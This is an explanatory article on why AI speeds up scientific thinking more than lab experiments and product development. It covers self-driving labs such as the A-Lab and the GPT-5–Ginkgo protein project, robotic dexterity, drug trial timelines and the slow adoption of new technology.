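Simulation works best where people know the rules of the system. Chip designers do almost all their testing on computers, and Malina credits simulation with nearly eliminating failed production runs, which were once common at Nvidia. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, but biologists have no such equations for a cell, or even a full list of its parts. Hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still have unknown functions. Battery materials fall in between. Chemists know the underlying physics but have to simplify it to make the calculations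 manageable, and Chen and colleagues' solid electrolyte conducted far worse than their simulations had predicted.

When the rules are unknown, a model has to learn from measurements, so experiments come first. The nonprofit Align to Innovate is collecting data on whether different microbes can make each of more than a million proteins. If a model learns to predict this, it could save weeks on every future protein. Predicting how long a monkey will live after a treatment is much harder, because each measurement lasts until the monkey dies. Cancer researchers also cannot watch the same cell change, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Prediction is therefore likely to replace short, standard laboratory tests long before it replaces the slow ones that cause the worst delays.

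### A growing backlog

By 2026, many scientists said AI had sped up their thinking more than their experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

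Some of the time saved by using AI goes into checking its output. Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking may require a laboratory test. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says he does not expect this checking time to disappear as models improve.

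Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. All the answers are also the scientists' own impressions. The published percentages do not separate the effect of AI from other things that can move a bottleneck, such as a cut in the laboratory budget. The team also did not assess whether the untested hypotheses were any good. A long list of bad ones would not be a bottleneck, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

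The three lead authors all work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists and so have an obvious interest in large time savings. The other partner was a research group at MIT. The backlog is a less flattering result, which makes it somewhat more believable, but DeepMind also invests in automated laboratories and would benefit if governments paid for more of them.

OpenAI's study of its own users, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), has the same conflict of interest. It analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or changes, and did so more often when the work required more expertise. The messages cannot show how often the scientists checked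 an answer in the laboratory.

Slow tests also limit how quickly AI can learn from its mistakes. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI that had to wait six weeks for each result could learn from fewer than nine successive experiments a year.

Google DeepMind describes the same problem in the terms of Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who held that science advances by making conjectures and trying to refute them. AI has made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them still takes laboratories and time. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in shared facilities, so the company wants governments to expand them and rent out bench space for testing AI's predictions. It has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and pays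 independent scientists to test hypotheses developed with its AI. It also wants more public money for automated laboratories, although it acknowledges that they are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster.

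## How far can robots take over laboratory work?

Large laboratories have used robots to move and measure liquids for decades, but people chose the experiments and interpreted the results. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and machines run it. By late 2026 such laboratories could run thousands of similar experiments with little help, but they still depended on people to prepare materials, repair machines and deal with anything unexpected.

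### One round of experiments

A laboratory that grows thin films of a semiconductor might work like this:

1. People decide what to improve, such as the quality of the crystal, and which settings the software may change within safe limits.
2. The software picks settings for the next film.
3. Another program checks that the equipment can carry out the plan and turns the plan into commands.
4. Machines heat the materials and grow the film.
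5. Instruments measure the film, and software reduces the measurement to a score.
6. The software adds the score to its model of how the settings affect quality, then picks again.

To pick settings, many laboratories use a method called Bayesian optimisation. In one common version, the software gives every possible setting x a value

a(x) = μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

and tries the setting with the highest value. Here μ(x) is the quality the model predicts, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ is how willing the laboratory is to gamble on settings it knows little about. Suppose the model predicts a quality of 70 at 650 °C, give or take 5, and 60 at 750 °C, give or take 20. With κ = 1 the values are 75 and 80, so the next film grows at 750 °C. With κ = 0.5 they are 72.5 and 70, and the software chooses 650 °C.

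*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a laboratory that used this method to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. Its software varied four settings and scored each film with an optical measure of disorder in the crystal. The best settings also worked on a different underlying surface without further tuning. They produced the first single-crystal films of one form of gallium oxide grown by sputtering, a process that knocks atoms off a solid and deposits them elsewhere.

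The researchers then found that most of the settings acted independently, and only temperature and oxygen had to be tuned together. A person who knew this could have found good settings by hand, adjusting one at a time and then refining those two, but nobody knew it before the experiments.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, became the best-known self-driving laboratory in 2023. Its robots mixed powders, baked them and measured the products with X-rays, which scatter off each crystalline material in a distinctive pattern. Software compared this pattern with the one predicted for the target material and proposed a new recipe if the match was poor. The laboratory tried to make 58 target materials in 17 days, and its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds.

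Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Many seemed to be known materials in which two metals share the same positions at random. The predictions had put each metal in its own position, and the two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the paper was later corrected.

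The robots had made real powders without human handling, so the dispute was mostly about how to interpret the results. This suggests that the thinking is not always easier to automate than the physical work. Misidentifying a product can also lead to further errors in a self-driving laboratory, because the software responds to a false success by trying more of the same.

By June 2026, according to Sisson, an AI agent was interpreting the A-Lab's results and proposing the next experiments. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, work stops and an alert goes to a graduate student, who can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

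Sisson says the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This is believable for the total number of samples, but much less so for the time each sample takes. In 2023 the lab got through about one target every seven hours, and Meyer points out in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that heating a sample in a furnace takes a robot as long as it takes a person. Most of the gain must therefore come from working at night and handling many samples in parallel.

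People still set the direction of the A-Lab's research and improve its machines. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect a similar division of labour, with AI exploring and running experiments on a large scale while people frame the problems and take responsibility.

### GPT-5 and the green protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, tested whether a general language model could run the loop. They chose cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a scanner can measure how much each mixture produced.

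OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times and used the remaining wells for controls and reference samples. Ginkgo's robots dispensed the liquids, left the mixtures to react for about 20 hours, and sent the measurements back to GPT-5. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost of the protein fell from the previous record of $698 a gram to $422.

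About half of this improvement came from a higher yield, which rose from 2.4 to 3.04 grams per litre. The rest came from a mixture that cost about 23% less per litre. Cell extract and DNA make up most of the cost, and this mixture used less of both. Cheaper chemicals accounted for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram.

The project had six rounds, and people changed something important in most of them.

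| Round | Plates | What people changed during the round or just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Diluted or replaced chemicals that the robots could not dispense evenly |
| 2 | 32 | Bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | Redesigned the DNA and improved the cell extract |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | Kept the same approach |
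| 6 | 128 | Introduced a new scoring method |

In the first round, identical mixtures on the same plate differed by more than 40%, enough to hide most real improvements. GPT-5 recorded the problem in its laboratory notes, but Ginkgo's staff had to find out which liquids were forming solids or dispensing badly. Their fixes after that round cut the typical variation to 17%.

The biggest jump in performance came in the fourth round. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that GPT-5 got its new tools at the same time as the better DNA and cell extract, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 did show some chemical knowledge of its own, suggesting several ingredients critical to the record-holders' result before it saw their paper. Running ordinary optimisation software on the same equipment would show how much that knowledge helped.

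The record also depended on manual work. The small wells in the robots' plates let in less oxygen than a test tube, so the team repeated the best experiments by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates. Another mixture cost $8 more per gram but produced more than twice as much in the plates, which makes it a better choice for an automated laboratory.

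GPT-5 rarely designed impossible experiments, partly because a program checked every plan. Only two of 480 plates had basic design faults. One contained nothing but two sugars because of a unit conversion error. In another case, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 added so many new chemicals that it specified a negative amount of water. The laboratory ran the experiment anyway with a slightly larger total volume.

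It is unclear how far the result applies to other proteins. The Decoder reports that when the team tried twelve more, a common test detected only six. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it tested one protein in one system, and that it still needed experienced people to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480.

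The schedule shows the remaining bottlenecks better than the word "autonomous" does. GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse each round and design the next, so an instant version would have saved about six hours over the six rounds. The reactions took 20 hours, so six rounds could in principle have taken a little over five days if all the plates in a round ran together, but the project took six months. Some of the difference was robot time, since the laboratory had hundreds of plates to run, but people also had to order supplies, improve the procedures and repeat tests by hand.

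### Crystals that grew at the first attempt

In August 2026, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues at Google reported in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* that they had used the company's Gemini model to write recipes for growing three semiconductors in a furnace. Each forms a sheet three atoms thick when hot vapours react on a surface. Gemini adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment and wrote the instructions that controlled it. All three materials grew at the first attempt, so good advice removed the need for repeated rounds of experiments.

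According to TechFeed, preparing such a recipe used to take days, but Gemini did it in minutes. People still loaded the samples by hand. The crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from carefully optimised recipes. Schmidgall does not know whether the recipes would work in another laboratory.

All three semiconductors were already well known, so Gemini could draw on years of published work. The same project also sought a safer way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials usually made by etching with hazardous chemicals. This harder problem took 25 rounds of human feedback. The product has the right kind of layers, but the team has not confirmed its atomic structure. This suggests that AI can save many experiments when it adapts known recipes, but fewer when the task requires a new one.

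Robots have also begun to handle delicate materials. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) describes Qumus, a small robotic laboratory at Princeton University that makes graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and builds transistors from it without human help. This is evidence that a robot can do work that once took a patient graduate student, at least in a laboratory built around the robot. It is not a discovery, as physicists have been making graphene since 2004.

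Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported in October 2026 that agents working with laboratory robots had found molecules that bind strongly to cancer targets. Strong binding is easy to measure in a dish, which makes it a good goal for such a system, but it is only an early step towards a drug.

### A common language for instruments

Connecting laboratory instruments takes a long time because a microscope, a pump and a robotic arm may each come from a different manufacturer with its own software, and specialists have to write programs to link them. According to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic released an early version of a common standard to speed up this work on 27 August 2026.

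Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a system in which every device gets a driver, software that accepts simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature". The driver also holds notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot's arm. An AI agent can collect these notes by interviewing the scientist. The driver turns them into a file listing what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust, and which safety limits apply.

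An agent that thinks too slowly to control a fast machine directly can instead write a program for the machine to follow. In one test, Anthropic's Claude moved a laser slightly, checked the beam's position with a camera, and tried again. Once it understood the controls, it wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

Anthropic's partners report promising early results:

- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran tests of how cells or molecules respond to different doses about three times as fast as before, using instruments connected to three incompatible computers.
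- At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to the exact frequency it needs. It succeeds 99.3% of the time without human help.
- A scientist at the Janelia research campus connected a microscope rig that had needed seven separate programs.

These are selected examples from partners of the company promoting the standard, and Anthropic has not published how often such projects fail. It does describe one mistake at the drug company Genentech, where protein samples foamed and Claude took the resulting errors for software bugs. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical. The standard also doesn't work with machines that have no programming interface, like the one in the A-Lab that needed a fake finger.

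### Why hands are harder than proofs

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people do both so easily that they don't notice how much the brain is calculating. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it.

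The explanation accounts for why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it does not mean that robots must remain clumsy. More practical obstacles are a lack of data, slow practice and the consequences of mistakes.

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but no similar record exists of what hands feel. A video may show a chemist tightening a cap without showing how hard she grips it or how the thread feels when it catches. Companies can collect data on touch by having people steer robots, but each robot produces only an hour of data per hour of work.

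Robots are slow to practice physical tasks because each attempt takes real time. An AI can attempt thousands of proofs at once and discard the failures. A robot that needs a minute to try picking up a vial can make at most 1,440 attempts a day, and someone may have to clean up the vials it breaks. Simulated practice has worked well for walking, but it is less reliable for handling powders that clump, liquids that foam and gloves that stick, because these are hard to simulate accurately.

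A long procedure also requires much greater reliability than a single movement. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the experiment, a procedure of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If every step in a procedure were as reliable as QuEra's laser controller, a hundred-step procedure would succeed only about half the time. A robot that could notice and correct its mistakes would do better. Repairing nine out of ten errors would raise a 99% success rate to 99.9%. Making robots better at recognising a jammed rack or a foaming sample may therefore matter as much as improving their dexterity. But some mistakes can't be corrected, such as dropping a rare tissue sample on the floor.

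### Knowledge that no protocol records

Some laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and who passed on details without always realising they were important.

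The notes in Anthropic's drivers, like the text files that scientists write for their agents, contain some of this knowledge, but only if a person knows what to write. Nobody at Genentech had thought to tell Claude about foam until it misread the error.

In 2025, AI advice did not quickly make up for a lack of practice. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted routine laboratory tasks, half with the help of language models and half with only the internet. The novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks. Very few people in either group did, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Models have also improved since then.

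Robots might also acquire tacit knowledge by practising. Claude learned to align the laser by moving it and watching what happened, without anybody explaining the technique. Unlike a technician's skill, the resulting script can be copied to another laboratory in seconds. It may need adjusting there, because laser setups differ, but the second laboratory would not have to start from nothing.

### Robots built for any task

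A self-driving laboratory avoids many of these problems by giving its robots standard plates, fixed positions and the same few movements. A general-purpose robot would have to work in ordinary laboratories, opening fridges, finding missing bottles and using machines designed for human fingers.

Price is no longer the main obstacle. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree launched its G1 humanoid robot at $16,000 in 2024, and the home robot maker 1X began taking orders for its Neo at $20,000 in October 2025. Both cost less than many laboratory instruments. The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, far fewer than the millions of people who work in laboratories and factories.

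The robots' skill was further behind. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, an advance over robots that worked only in familiar rooms. But in that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, a Stanford-led competition with 50 long simulated household tasks, the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. 1X planned to have its staff operate Neo remotely for chores it could not do alone. These results are a year old and probably understate what robots could do by the end of 2026.

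A laboratory is in some ways easier for robots than a home, because the bottles are labeled and the benches stay in place. But the work has to meet a higher standard, since leaving out one ingredient can ruin an experiment, while a bedroom with a sock left on the floor is still mostly tidy.

### Which experiments suit a robot

Automation works best when an experiment uses standard containers, has to be repeated many times and gives a result that an instrument can read. Liquid handling is the clearest case. GPT-5's experiments needed little more than moving drops between wells, waiting and measuring green light. Much solution chemistry is similar. Powders are harder to handle because they clog, spill and stick, but the A-Lab showed that robots can do it.

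The number of repetitions matters because somebody has to set up the robot. Suppose that automating a procedure takes an engineer 40 hours and saves a scientist half an hour per run. The robot would need to do 80 runs to save as much time as the set-up took. If a common standard for instruments cut the set-up to two hours, four runs would be enough. Faster set-up could therefore make it worth automating many experiments that nobody automates today. But Anthropic's standard shortens only the programming, so set-up would still take longer for a procedure that needs a new gripper or sample holder.

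Renting reduces the cost further. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened a laboratory that accepts experiments from researchers anywhere, with prices starting at $39 a run. It is also building a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy that should be operating by 2030. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated facilities. These investments mainly help scientists whose experiments the machines can already do.

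Robots are poorly suited to animal research. Cameras can watch a mouse and a machine can dispense its food, but injecting a struggling animal or noticing that it looks ill takes skill, and a mistake causes suffering as well as lost data. Field work is hard to automate because of the surroundings, though the sample itself is simple. One of Anthropic's partners, Tetsuwan Scientific, used its standard to automate DNA tests for a study of pollution in a Californian creek. The tests suit a robot very well, but a person still has to collect the water.

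Building one-off apparatus may be the hardest laboratory work to automate. A physicist who builds a new detector does many of the steps only once, often with parts she has made or modified herself, so there is no routine for a robot to learn. AI can help once the apparatus exists, as it did with QuEra's lasers.

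## What slows the path from a discovery to a product in use?

A discovery has to work only once, but a product has to work every time, at a price people will pay. Commercialisation covers everything between a working result and a product in wide use, and its early stages take most of the money spent on research and development. According to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, the United States spent $138 billion in 2023, or 15% of the total, on basic research, which has no particular use in view. It spent $174 billion, or 19%, on applied research, which aims at a particular use. The other $625 billion, about two thirds, went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products and processes.

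Development took 66% of research and development spending in 1953, and its share has stayed between 58% and 69% since, even though computers made calculation far cheaper. This share is a poor guide to how much AI could do, because development includes writing new software, which is almost all thinking. The full cost of commercialisation is higher, since building factories and selling products don't count as research and development.

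### Six steps after the first success

A step between a discovery and a product in use can be slow because nobody has worked out what to do, because physical processes take time, or because other people have not yet agreed.

| Step | What has to happen | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers turn a result into a reliable design | Thinking, then matter, since each design needs testing |
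| Scale-up | Production grows from grams to tonnes | Matter |
| Safety testing | People or machines use the product long enough to reveal harm | Matter, and the consent of volunteers |
| Approval | A regulator or large customer accepts the evidence | Consent |
| Factories and supply chains | Firms build plants and sign up suppliers | Matter, and the consent of investors and planners |
| Adoption | Users buy the product and reorganise their work around it | Consent, then matter |

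Thinking helps at every step, but often only up to a point. A tank ten times as long, wide and deep as a flask holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface area. Each litre therefore has a tenth as much surface to lose heat through, and a reaction that stays cool in the flask may boil in the tank. Engineers can calculate this in advance, and better models could let them build fewer pilot plants. Deposits that build up in the pipes over several months are harder to foresee without running a plant for that long.

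A factory needs land, permits, a grid connection and machines that other firms build to order. AI could draft all the applications in an afternoon, but neighbours could still object to the factory. An entrepreneur also has to decide that the factory is worth building and bear the loss if it isn't.

### Ten years of trials

Some of the best records of these delays come from drug development, because companies must test drugs on people in numbered phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) collects the usual figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

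| Phase | Question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe in more people? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 in 100. The phase 3 figure looks low beside Teslo's 58%, which would raise the overall rate to 13 in 100. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) repeats the common estimate that about 90% of drugs fail, which puts the success rate between the two, at about 10 in 100.

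The three phases add up to about seven years at most, but IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Regulatory review accounts for part of the difference, and companies often run more than one trial in a phase. Much of the rest is time between trials, when companies analyse results, raise money or decide whether to continue. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months.

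Clinical development is not getting steadily faster. In *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer reports that it took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months in 2025. O'Dwyer blames late decisions and teams that aren't ready for the next trial. IQVIA sells services meant to fix both problems, but the growing gaps between trials are consistent with his explanation.

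Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The cost estimate comes from a 2016 study of confidential company data by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, and it includes the cost of drugs that failed. Companies spent about $1.4 billion of this. The rest was the return investors gave up while they waited, so faster development would lower the total even if no trial became cheaper.

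### AI-designed drugs in trials

By 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA plans to decide in mid-March 2027, using results from nearly 3,000 patients. In the two main trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo.

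It is doubtful whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target protein was already known. Nimbus's own head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The company identified the compound in 2020, and reaching an approval decision in seven years would be fast. But psoriasis treatments are quicker to test because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared.

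Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, has a much stronger claim. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says AI identified the protein to block and helped design the molecule. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that Insilico reached a drug candidate in 18 months and finished the first small tests in people within 30 months of starting to look for a target. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. This is promising, but a small, short trial can easily exaggerate a benefit. The phase 3 trial began in 2026 and will treat about 320 patients in China for a year each.

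Other AI drugs have failed. Bilodeau describes a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, from Verge Genomics, that did not get past an early trial. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, lists three more:

- DSP-1181, which IntuitionLabs calls the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in 2020. Its developers dropped it two years later.
- BEN-2293, which did not work well enough in a 2023 trial.
- SGR-2921, which Schrödinger stopped developing in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

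Success rates are more informative than individual cases. The University of Chicago's ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, 80% to 90% of which succeeded in phase 1, compared with about half of drugs in the past. In phase 2, around 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small firms. This is well above the rate for similar programmes without AI, but only slightly above the FDA's figure of 70% for all drugs. The size of AI's advantage therefore depends heavily on which drugs are used for comparison.

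The pattern is consistent with how companies use AI. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, for example whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the blood. Phase 2 also tests the biological idea that blocking a particular protein will help patients. Roland found that most of the AI programmes designed molecules against targets that biologists already knew, so AI had little chance to improve the idea. The drugs that passed phase 1 did not fail more often in phase 2, which suggests that AI was not just pushing weak candidates further along. Too few have completed phase 3 to compare.

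Better drug targets could matter more than faster design. If AI raised phase 2 success from 33% to 66%, the same number of new candidates would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each would still take as long to develop. So far, the number of new drugs launched each year has barely changed. Companies launched 79 worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, based on drugs already in late trials.

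### What faster discovery could save

If the whole path takes 15 years and trials take 10, discovery and laboratory work take the other five, so faster discovery can save at most about five years. This split is rough because 15 years is an upper figure and 10 is a median. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| What changes | Years to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1 |
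| Discovery and laboratory work take 18 months | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| Discovery and laboratory work become instant | 10 | 1.5 |
| A six-month regulatory review becomes instant | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Companies run one trial per phase, with no gaps | About 7 | 2.1 |

The second row is optimistic, because Insilico's 18 months did not include all the animal tests a drug needs before human trials. The last row uses the longest of the FDA's usual phase lengths. With the shortest, the three phases would take about two years, and the speed-up would be more than sevenfold. Trial length therefore matters far more than the speed of finding the molecule.

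In 2019, Insilico began the target search that led to rentosertib. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, as one of the lead investigators' forecasts would allow, the whole path will have taken about 11 years. Eliminating the 18 months of discovery would shorten it by only about a seventh.

### Limits that society chooses

In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use eleven months later. An instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. But eleven months is far less than the usual ten years, so much of the delay is avoidable. Moderna overlapped steps that normally follow one another, the US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and 30,000 volunteers joined the final trial within three months.

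Most drugs could not match this vaccine's pace. Researchers had already studied related viruses for years, infections were so common that the trial soon had enough cases to analyze, and the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. A drug that slows lung scarring needs many months to show any benefit, regardless of regulation.

Society can choose how much proof to require. In the earlier osteoporosis example, each group needed about 3,800 patients at the usual significance level of 5%. The factor of 7.84 in that formula is (1.96 + 0.84)². Raising the level to 10% changes the 1.96 to 1.645 and reduces the number needed to about 3,000 patients per group, but a useless drug would then pass by luck 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. AI can calculate this trade-off but cannot settle how many useless drugs a country should accept in return for getting good ones sooner.

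AI might save the most time in recruitment. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats each patient for one year. It enrolled its first patient in September 2026 and should report its main results in October 2029, which leaves about two years for finding patients and analysing the data. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma, expects to need more than two years to recruit 786 people for each of two trials. Software that searches medical records could find suitable patients sooner, though they and their doctors would still have to agree.

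AI could also shorten the gaps between trials. O'Dwyer suggests using it to prepare for the next phase while the current one is still running, so that a company can decide within weeks of the results. AI could also help draft the application to the regulator, which is mostly desk work. Faster review would help less, since the priority review of zasocitinib takes only about six months. According to Roland, the FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, and Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer.

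Trials could be shorter if regulators accepted early measurements in place of final outcomes. A regulator that accepts an increase in bone density as proof that a drug prevents fractures does not have to wait for bones to break. AI could search old trials for early measurements that reliably predict the final outcome. But an early measurement can be dangerously misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A trial reported in 1989 found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo. Only a trial that waited to count deaths could reveal this, so regulators have a strong reason to be slow to accept an AI's prediction in place of an outcome.

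### How long factories took to use electricity

Approval does not mean that people will use a product. In 2022, Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill that works in the same way as zasocitinib, and hoped it would be a blockbuster. Its sales in 2025 were only $291 million. Taking a new pill also requires far less adjustment than using a technology that changes how people work.

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that their share took about another 20 years to reach half. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

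In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to limit the length of the shafts, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a single large electric motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. The greater benefit came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and switch off idle machines.

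Part of this delay was the time engineers took to work out the new layout, which an AI might have proposed in the 1880s. Electricity also had to become cheaper. But many owners had sound buildings and engines that they had no reason to scrap. If a factory lasts 40 years and its owner rebuilds only when it wears out, half of all factories will still have the old layout after 20 years, however good the new design is.

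Adoption has become faster since then. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found in 2010 that the technologies reached countries an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

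The delay also depends on how much the user has to change. More than half of American adults had a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone, and they could start using it the day they bought it. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In September 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, only about a tenth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share has probably risen since, but the figure suggests that firms can take years to make software part of their ordinary work, even when it needs no new building.

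### Are ideas scarce, or is putting them to use the problem?

If adoption and markets are the main limit, an AI that produces more ideas will mostly lengthen the queue. Economists disagree about this. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues argued that ideas themselves are getting harder to find. They started from a simple equation:

growth in productivity = research productivity × number of researchers

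If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be achieving less. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Crop yields kept growing by 1.5% a year while research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

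An article in the magazine Asterisk objects that the equation counts every obstacle to growth as a shortage of ideas. If plant breeders produce excellent seeds and farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the breeders appear to have failed. The article relies instead on a 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which measured ideas by patents. The average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data vary too much to rule out no change. The study counts a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, and breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled.

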